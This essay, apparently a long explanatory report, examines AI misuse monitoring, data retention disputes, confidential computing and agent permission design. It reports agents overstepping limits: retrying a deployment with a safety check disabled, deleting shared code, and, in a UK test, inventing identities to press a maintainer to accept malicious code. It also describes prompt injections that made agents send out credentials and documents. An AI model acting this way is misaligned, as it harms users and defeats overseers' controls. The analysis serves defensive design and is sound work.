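A chemical plant's event log lists alarms, commands and pressure limits by device and time. Engineers use it after an explosion to work out which valve moved first, but anyone who steals it learns the plant's layout and the pressure at which its safety system acts.

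Car crash recorders intrude little on drivers' privacy because a crash is unmistakable. The device can discard everything except the last few seconds, and most drivers never produce a saved record. Misuse of an AI model often produces no such clear signal, and the relevant requests may be weeks old by the time anyone recognises it.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An honest engineer might ask any of these questions.

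Some invented figures show what a monitor gains by remembering. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. In a given month, each attacker has a 90% chance of asking about the weakness, and the same chance of asking about remote access and about detection. For everyone else the chance is 2% per question, and the questions are independent. The first question alone then comes from 90 attackers and about 20,000 other people. All three come from

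100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 attackers and 1,000,000 × 0.02³ = 8 others.

A monitor that keeps records of the whole month's requests can flag 81 accounts, 90% of them correctly, while a filter that checks one request at a time has to either block 20,000 innocent accounts or let nearly everyone through.

That figure depends heavily on who the other customers are. If they include 1,000 professional security testers who ask the same questions as attackers, the monitor also flags 729 of the testers. Only 9% of the 810 flagged accounts then belong to attackers, and somebody has to distinguish them from the testers.

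Anthropic gives two reasons for examining requests together. The first is that someone using a company's stolen credentials sends requests that look ordinary individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that such thefts have already led to misuse. The second is that agents can divide up an attack. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

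A monitor has to keep some record, but not necessarily the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. In the example, three yes-or-no marks per account would be enough. But if analysts later discovered a new kind of attack, they could not search earlier traffic for it, because the marks would show only what someone had already thought to look for.

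How long to keep the records is also unclear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing that it has to be 30 days. An attacker who leaves 20 days between the three questions needs 40 days to ask them all, so a 30-day store never holds all three. However, the software's owner may repair the weakness while the attacker waits.

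### What a month of stored traffic exposes

The amount of text a provider stores equals the daily traffic multiplied by the number of days the provider keeps it. If a customer sends 10,000 requests a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, a thief who copies the store once, at any time, gets 300,000 requests. If the provider instead deletes each request after ten seconds of processing, the thief gets about one on average.

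Deletion helps less against an intruder who stays. Someone who reads live traffic for 30 days gets 300,000 requests even if the provider stores nothing, and 600,000 if they can also copy stored requests. The provider's employees are another risk. Anthropic promised to log all human access to retained data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Logging helps catch employees who pry, but only after they have read something.

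Courts can also make a provider keep records longer than it promised. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic (requests sent by customers' own programs), including conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved. In November, the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

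The preservation order, which required OpenAI to stop deleting records, did not affect API customers with zero data retention because there were no records to keep. This is the clearest practical advantage of storing nothing. Encryption cannot fully match it as long as someone the court can compel holds the key.

### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic had prepared the change to its retention policy for months. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by 2 April 2026 the company had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required data retention for both. Under this rule, set out in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers on every platform for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer.

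When customers with zero data retention agreements used these models, the new rule overrode those agreements. Forrester noted that these customers could not opt out. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that they could use other models, including the latest Opus, under the old terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that if one more company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

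In a risk report in August, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but predicted that its retention policy would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while OpenAI keeps its promise of zero data retention. The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

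Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, telling investors that Anthropic would probably change course once it saw the effect on revenue. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which the customer stores the data, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. A public beta of EFS opened on 23 November.

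Anthropic still listed the temporary option in late November, by then with Fable 5.2 added. The option covers eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Filters still check each request from these customers, but Anthropic does not store the history it had called essential. Anthropic may have judged that established companies were unlikely to misuse the model, or that losing them was worse than the risk. It has not published figures that would distinguish the two explanations. Non-enterprise subscribers, who have less bargaining power, remained under the June policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

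### Who holds the text and who gets the alert

Both replacements put the stored text under the customer's control and let software search it. They differ in detail.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing encrypted storage of its own | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
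| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and other metadata |
| Who can examine the text | The customer | The customer |
| How a customer contests an alert | By choosing to send OpenAI the relevant material | By reviewing the case and reporting back |
| Status in late November 2026 | Rollout under way since September | Public beta for eligible customers |

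Under EFS, the customer's prompts and answers go to the customer's own storage, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, said Anthropic's software would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in that company's environment.

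When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. In engineering, a safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, so the name may confuse people who work in both fields. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the file gives the kind of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found.

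That review may be difficult because the customer's own staff cannot directly read the protected safety records, as Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation. A team that wants to look up a flagged transcript may therefore need its own logs, and it would do better to check this before the first alert. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS also does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The gap for managed agents matters because the monitoring is meant to follow activity such as an agent's long tasks.

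*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the path of an alert. Automated systems examine related interactions wherever the customer keeps them. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the narrow signal in the table and decides whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps these images for its staff to review because US law requires it to report such material.

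OpenAI did not explain in August how its software could read the text while its staff could not. It promised a technical white paper for September and began the rollout that month, but there is no sign that the paper had appeared by late November. Customers have so far had to trust OpenAI's claim that its staff cannot read the text.

### What a chip can prove about the software it runs

Encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt the text to answer a question or search for misuse. *Homomorphic encryption* avoids this by calculating with encrypted data. In a toy version, a customer hides the numbers 12 and 30 by adding the secret numbers 500 and 700 to them. The provider adds the results, 512 and 730, and returns 1,242. The customer then subtracts 1,200 to get 42, and the provider never learns the original numbers. An AI model needs far more complicated arithmetic,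 and *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, judged the method too immature for that scale.

The practical alternative is *confidential computing*, which decrypts data only inside a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read and where debugging tools are disabled. A remote customer cannot check these protections directly, so the hardware sends a signed statement of what it is running, a process called *remote attestation*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines how it works.

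1. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software and combines it with the fingerprints before it.
2. The chip signs the final result with a key that never leaves the hardware.
3. A separate *keyserver* compares the result with the value for approved software.
4. If the two match, the keyserver releases the key that decrypts the customer's text.

Suppose the fingerprints of three programs are 5, 8 and 3, and that at each step the chip multiplies its running total by 10, adds the next fingerprint and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The totals are 5, 58 and 1. If someone replaces the second program with one whose fingerprint is 9, the totals become 5, 59 and 11, and the keyserver does not release the key. Real fingerprints are so long that nobody can feasibly construct a different program with the same result.

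A valid attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software copied every prompt to the provider, its fingerprint would still match. Customers or their auditors therefore have to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. They also have to trust that the hardware maker's signing key has not leaked and that the chip measures software correctly. In 2025 Anthropic still expected to rely on its computing suppliers for the physical security of data centres and for the software that separates one virtual machine from another. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments by attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to a server's memory, an attack that requires physical access.

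OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November 2026. It uses confidential computing to isolate their data while the model processes it. Neither of the monitoring systems comes with a promise of such isolation.

### Six months of logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some records regardless of what a provider promises its customers. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 will require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different rule.

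The Act does not generally require a log to contain every prompt and answer. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, it lists what to record, including the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the designer has to decide how much detail an investigator would need. European data protection law gives designers a reason to record less, since it forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

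Neither company's monitoring store seems designed to meet these duties. A bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan would need six months of logs that its own staff could use in an investigation. EFS keeps text for 30 days in a form that the staff cannot read directly. Gogia says OpenAI's system is not a forensic record for businesses and that OpenAI has not claimed it is. The bank would probably keep a separate log. At 10,000 requests a day, six months of full text would cover about 1.8 million requests, six times as many as the store that customers objected to in June. The bank would control this log, but the log would be a larger target, so recording the decision and the facts behind it may be wiser than recording the whole conversation.

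### Whether cryptography gives both monitoring and privacy

Tetali, who leads privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, takes the unification view in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Tetali argues that people who see a trade-off between safety and privacy assume that safety requires broad visibility into users' data. Encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong guardrails without routine human access, and they give guarantees an auditor can check.

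The argument works well in one common situation, where an honest customer wants to know whether a thief is using its account and an honest provider wants to tell it. Software in a protected environment can read the month's traffic and send out only an alert. A provider could also have the environment block the model from running until a safety classifier has signed the request, an idea Anthropic raised in 2025. An intruder who took over the provider's other servers then could not bypass the classifier. The same mechanism would serve both safety and security, as with the secret-key message code that replaced a checksum.

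The alert itself can still reveal something. If there are eight categories and four levels of severity, an alert has 32 possible values, or five bits of information. It would take about 20 alerts to leak a random 16-character password, and leaking a document would take too many to go unnoticed. But a provider under pressure from a government could add a category for anyone who discusses a certain protest, and a single alert would then expose a customer. Privacy under this design therefore depends on who may change the categories and whether customers learn of the change.

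Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, and they resemble the case of the certified controller that needs an urgent patch. Each improvement to the monitor changes its fingerprint. If customers approve new fingerprints automatically, attestation protects them very little against a provider that inserts a harmful update. If an auditor first examines every update, attackers can use a new method until the examination ends. Auditors could shorten this delay by approving once what the program can read and send, then letting the provider change only the detection rules. The protest example shows that these rules also need some supervision.

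Customer-held storage may also weaken detection across companies. Anthropic justified retention by the need to compare activity across time and accounts. If an attacker steals one key from a customer of Amazon's service and another from a customer of Google's, the evidence is split between two places, and each cloud company runs its own monitoring. Alerts can be compared centrally, but the early steps of a divided attack may not trigger any. Cryptographers have methods for comparing private records without pooling them, though neither provider has said that it uses them for this purpose.

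### Alerts that nobody at the provider can check

Of the 810 accounts in the earlier example, 737 belonged to legitimate customers. Under the June policy, an Anthropic employee could open the flagged text and clear most of the security testers. Under the newer designs, the provider sees 810 nearly identical alerts. If it suspends all the accounts, it cuts off about ten legitimate customers for every attacker. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives beyond inviting customers to share information.

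A customer can usually show that an alert was mistaken by giving the provider the relevant documents, but the customers who most need confidentiality are the least able to do this. A law firm, for example, may have no right to share its client's documents, and would then have to choose between losing its account and breaching its duty to the client.

The value of the customer's own review depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen the account or an agent has exceeded its instructions, the customer wants the misuse to stop and has good reason to answer honestly. If the customer is the abuser, they receive the alert themselves and can falsely report that the activity was a penetration test. The provider may still suspend them, but must do so without seeing the text.

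Restricting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this danger, much as verified accounts do for guardrails. A criminal would have to set up a convincing company or work inside a real one. The protection is weaker when a customer builds a product for others, because the abuser may be one of that customer's clients. Anthropic already lets certain products offer temporary zero data retention to their own eligible business customers.

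Even an honest customer needs people to read the alerts. A large bank has a security team on duty at weekends, but a firm with 40 employees may not look until Monday. For both, as Gogia commented on OpenAI's design, zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without removing it. An intruder with administrator rights could also delete the stored text or withdraw the monitor's key. The provider would then have to either keep serving the account with a safety measure switched off or stop serving it, which would give the intruder another way to cause a denial of service.

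An outside reviewer could handle some of the disputed cases. The customer and the provider would agree in advance on someone with the necessary clearance, such as a retired judge if the customer is a law firm. The reviewer could open only the flagged transcripts, and only with a key from each side. An abusive customer could refuse to provide its key, but the provider could make cooperation a condition of service. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group representing large US banks and other firms, asked Anthropic to settle when, if ever, a human may look. Allowing an agreed reviewer to look would be a more useful answer than ruling out human review entirely.

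### The detection rates that nobody has published

The amount of text a store exposes can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Anthropic and OpenAI have given examples and plausible reasoning about how much misuse a store helps detect, but their announcements contain no detection rate for any of the designs.

Testers could stage attacks to measure how well different safeguards detect misuse. They would divide harmful tasks among several sessions and accounts, mix them with ordinary traffic, and run the same recordings through each safeguard: a filter with no memory, automated monitoring of text held by the customer, and monitoring with human review by the provider. They should also vary how long records are kept. If testers catch nearly as many attacks with seven days of records as with 30, the provider can keep three-quarters less data.

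The test would have to be fairly large. If human review caught 90% of attacks and automated monitoring alone caught 85%, a trial with 200 separate attacks for each would be too small to establish a real difference, because two equally good methods would differ that much by chance about one time in eight. With 700 attacks each, that would happen less than once in 200 trials. Testing both methods on the same attacks would make the comparison more precise.

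Providers should report false alarms separately. They could publish how many alerts they send per 1,000 customers, how many of those alerts customers report as mistakes, and how often an appeal restores a suspended account. Customers' reports will be too favourable when the customer is the abuser, so an outside reviewer should check a random sample with the customers' consent. Providers should also report the time from alert to action, with separate figures for nights and weekends.

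Within six months, Anthropic's enterprise customers used closely related models with 30-day retention, with temporary zero retention and with EFS, which amounts to a rough experiment. Anthropic could publish how much serious misuse it confirmed under each arrangement, including cases it learned of only from victims or the police. The groups are not strictly comparable, because cautious companies chose zero retention and attackers' methods changed over the year. But if victims reported no more misuse from customers with zero retention than from the others, the case for making those customers keep a month of records would look weak.

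## How much an AI agent may do without approval

Monitoring detects harm after an agent has acted, whereas permissions limit what it can do. But a limit that stops an intruder can also stop someone trying to prevent harm. Designers of cockpit doors, control rooms and medical implants faced this problem before designers of AI agents did.

### Locked out in an emergency

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight left the cockpit, and within 30 seconds the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Someone outside rang, knocked and then struck the door violently. BEA, the French air-accident investigator, concluded that the door's security design made it impossible to get in before the aircraft hit the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

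The door had an emergency code in case the pilots lost consciousness. Typing it set off a buzzer in the cockpit, and after 15 seconds the door unlocked for five seconds unless someone inside moved a switch to LOCK. Moving the switch to LOCK disabled the keypad for five minutes, and doing so again restarted the five minutes. BEA's history of the flight lists one ordinary request for entry and no emergency-code signal, but the code could not have opened the door against a co-pilot who kept using the switch. The design protected against hijackers and against pilots losing consciousness, and it left the final decision on entry with whoever was in the cockpit.

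The German aviation association BDL set up a task force to reconsider that choice. BDL's *Task Force on Airline Safety* (2015) considered nine alternatives, including unlocking the door from the ground and a crew code that nobody inside could override. It recommended no short-term change to the lock. The task force assumed that an attack from outside was still the most likely threat, and international rules required the final decision to stay in the cockpit.

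The effect of adding a second person to the cockpit was just as hard to judge. Three days after the crash, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. BDL's task force thought this increased safety, though the unions suggested that airlines could abolish the rule. In 2016 EASA left the decision to the airlines. German airlines dropped the rule the next year because they had concluded that it did not increase safety and led to "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", according to Ynetnews. EASA (2026) revised its advice again in May, citing research that two-person occupancy can reduce the risks that reinforced doors create when a pilot is incapacitated. Both arguments are plausible, and such crashes are too rare to tell from their number which is right.

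In a control room, the barrier may be a login screen. Many office systems lock an account after five wrong passwords. If a control room has ten accounts, an attacker who can reach the login screen can lock out every operator with 50 wrong passwords. A tired operator can also lock an account by mistyping the password. Enforcing a delay between attempts does less damage than locking the account. At one attempt every ten seconds, an attacker gets 8,640 guesses a day and needs about 33,000 years on average to find a random password of eight lower-case letters. The system has to count attempts separately for each terminal, or the attacker's guesses would keep the operator from logging in.

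Implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, have to accept commands from strangers in an emergency. In 2008, American researchers showed that they could reprogram one by radio from a few centimetres away. Requiring a secret key would prevent this, but paramedics treating an unconscious traveller would not have the key. With most defibrillators, they can instead hold a magnet over the patient's chest, which suspends the shocks until someone removes it. This is a better model for agent permissions than the cockpit door, because it lets a person close enough to touch the patient do only one thing, for a short time.

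### Breaking the glass

*Break-glass* access lets someone bypass a normal restriction in an emergency, provided that the system records the entry and a person reviews it afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. In a hospital, a doctor who gives a reason can open the record of a patient they are not treating.

Allowing emergency access and reviewing it later fails when people use it every day. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a hospital's access logs in 2006 and found that staff used the emergency route too often for it to be an exception. Many of the reasons they gave were uninformative. A reviewer of such logs is unlikely to find an employee who opened a neighbour's file out of curiosity. Frequent use also suggests that the ordinary permissions are too narrow for the work.

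### Permissions for repairing a server

Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has misunderstood its task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from a legitimate user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Denying the agent access to the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

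Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a program's code, and another tried to restructure a live database. When a safety check blocked a deployment, an agent tried again with the check turned off.

Suppose an online shop's server fails at 2 a.m. because a change made the previous evening caused the shop's program to fill the disk with logs. An agent has to find the cause, free some space, undo the change, restart the program and check that orders go through. The table shows the permissions the agent might ask for.

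| Permission | Needed, dangerous or both | Why it is dangerous | Narrower form |
|---|---|---|---|
| See disk use and program status | Needed | – | – |
| Place a test order | Needed | – | – |
| Read the logs | Both | They may hold passwords, or instructions an attacker has planted | Replace passwords with labels |
| Delete files | Both | The agent could destroy orders, or evidence of an intrusion | Move old logs to another disk |
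| Change the logging setting | Both | Turning logging off would hide an intruder | Restore a saved version only |
| Restart the program | Both | Repeated restarts would keep the shop closed | Three restarts an hour |
| Change the customer database | Dangerous | Errors could affect every customer | Withhold |
| Use the administrator's password | Dangerous | It opens every other system | Withhold |
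| Change its own permissions | Dangerous | It would cancel all the other limits | Withhold |

Four of the six permissions that the repair needs are dangerous, so refusing everything risky would block the repair. The owner can instead grant narrower versions of these permissions, which keep most of the benefit. For example, moving the logs frees as much space as deleting them, and someone can move them back.

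Giving an agent too little permission can also cause damage. An agent that may stop the program but not restart it can leave the shop worse off. The owner should therefore let the agent reverse any action it is allowed to take, and have the system save a copy of the server before the agent begins. This also helps if somebody has to halt the agent partway through.

Now suppose the agent discovers that the disk is full because an intruder has been collecting customer records on it. The urgent fix is to block the intruder's network address, but the agent doesn't have permission to change the firewall. A break-glass rule could work like the code on the cockpit door. The agent requests the extra permission, and if the engineer on call doesn't refuse within five minutes, the agent gets it for ten minutes. An attacker who has hijacked the agent could make the same request and get the permission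 if the engineer slept through the alarm. An unanswered request should therefore unlock only actions that someone can reverse, such as blocking an address, and not actions such as sending data outside the company.

Reviewing emergency access afterwards is less useful for agents than for hospital staff. A doctor tempted to read a neighbour's file may fear losing their job, but a hijacked agent follows the attacker's instructions regardless. The review can still help people repair the damage, and it shows whether the agent needs emergency access so often that its normal permissions should change.

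### Approval prompts that people stop reading

A developer can have the agent ask before each risky step instead of fixing all the permissions in advance. Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users accepted about 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

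These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones.

A test with planted commands provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

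The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also sells the classifier that performed well. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same early and late in a session.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. The engineers at the Saudi petrochemical plant did something similar when they left the controllers' keys in the "program" position. A strict approval rule can therefore give less protection than a looser one that people leave on.

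A sandbox can replace many of the approval prompts. Anthropic's version, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent asks for approval only when it needs to go outside those limits. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could alter the system to escape the network limit. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

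An illustrative calculation shows what fewer prompts could achieve. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and that a reviewer who checks all 1,000 catches the harmful one 40% of the time. Now add a filter that passes only 50 actions to the reviewer and includes the harmful one 95% of the time. If the reviewer, with so much less to read, catches 80% of the harmful actions that arrive, the chance of catching this one is

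0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

At 20 seconds per action, the reviewer's work also falls from more than five and a half hours to 17 minutes.

The improvement depends on the reviewer paying more attention. If attention stays at 40%, the filter lowers the catch rate to 38%. Even if attention rises to 80%, the filter has to send the reviewer more than half of the harmful actions to beat a full review. An attacker who learns what the filter treats as routine could reduce that share. If it fell to 40%, the reviewer would catch 32% of all the attacker's harmful actions.

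Anthropic's testers were far less attentive than this example assumes. They caught 17% early in a session, and at that rate the filter and reviewer together would catch only about 16%. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands itself does much better, at 89%. Adding the testers would have raised this only to 89.6%, or 943 of the 1,053 commands, because they refused just six that the classifier had allowed.

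In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which works only if they get few enough requests to read each one.

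### Broad access in a British test

The most detailed evidence on what agents do with broad access comes from the August 2026 *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran a hacking test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

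The test conditions were unusual. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. The instructions did not forbid using the internet or deceiving people. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to infer that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI did not monitor the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

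Access alone does not explain the behaviour, because the models used it very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also had no comparison group with restricted internet access. Still, an agent without an internet connection could not have written to the maintainer. The agents needed tools, but AISI could have supplied them from a local store.

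A list of approved addresses does not protect enough on its own, because an agent's permissions must also specify what it may do at each address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its approved list. Someone showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credentials. OpenAI's agents likewise escaped through a package service that the designers had approved.

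### The costs of narrow access

Nobody seems to have published a count of repairs that failed because an agent lacked permission. The available evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's experience with its own products. One of them, Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that in this case could reach only the folders the user selected. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so the agent could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the part that converses and plans out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security.

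The isolation intended to contain the agent also kept out the security software that customers use to monitor their computers, which made it harder for them to notice an attack. Customers' security teams discovered this when they evaluated the product. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Automatic refusals can leave a task unfinished. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. When it runs unattended, the program ends instead. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. Such errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that needs a suspicious-looking command to repair a server will probably try several versions of it. The chance that three particular actions in a row are all wrongly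 blocked is therefore probably higher than the figure for independent errors, which is about one in 16 million. An unattended program could then end before the server is repaired.

Anthropic also reports that customers who use the classifier instead of approval prompts produce about 25% more finished code changes. This suggests that constant approval prompts slow work, but customers who chose this mode may already have been more productive.

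### Who decides in an emergency

On the unification view, most of these conflicts come from crude permissions. A sandbox lets the agent act more freely inside a boundary while limiting what an attacker can do outside it, and the narrower permissions in the server table also serve both safety and security. Anthropic's repair of Cowork supports this view, since the redesign made the product more reliable with little loss of security. The view is less useful when the agent needs a permission that nobody foresaw.

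The trade-off view deals with that gap by ranking the competing goals before an emergency, as aviation did when it gave the pilots the final decision on opening the cockpit door. A shop could decide that its agent may close the shop to protect customer records but may never send data out to keep the shop open. The rule about essential functions does not provide this ranking, just as it does not for emergency stops on railways. A ranking can also fail in a case that the people who set it thought unlikely, as happened on the Germanwings flight, so its owner should revise it when the threats change.

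Under the separation view, the operations team would decide what the agent needs for its work, and the security team would control the outer boundary and the emergency permissions. Neither the agent nor a hurried engineer could then widen the agent's access alone. The trouble with Cowork and customers' security software shows that separate owners can miss problems if they do not talk early. Each team also needs someone on call, or repairs will be delayed when one team is unavailable.

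For routine work, the evidence favours good permission design, because a sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts and the damage an agent can do. Emergencies still need a ranking of priorities and a named person who can apply it.

### Trials of permissions and reviewers

Testers could compare permission designs on copies of a working server. One group of agents would have broad access, another would ask a person before each action, a third would work in a sandbox with a classifier, and a fourth would have narrow permissions and a break-glass rule. Each group would face the same ordinary faults, intrusions and planted instructions from an attacker. Testers would record how many repairs succeeded, how long they took, how much harm the agents did and how many servers they left half-repaired. If one design did best on all four measures, the unification view would be right about this kind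 of work. If the designs that prevented the most harm also left the most servers half-repaired, someone would have to decide whether preventing harm or completing repairs mattered more.

Human reviewers need to be tested in a separate trial, on projects they care about and with their general consent to planted prompts. With about 30 reviewers in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 76% in the illustrative example. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured, to 20%, would require more than 500 reviewers in each group.

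Testers could also repeat AISI's test inside a simulated internet, giving some agents open access, some a local store of tools and some no connection. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs. If it did so in none of 43 independent runs with the local store, testers could claim with 95% confidence that the rate under that setup was below about 7%. They should also count how many tasks each group solved by the intended route. If the agents with the local store solved as many as those with open access, open access would have added risk without improving the work.
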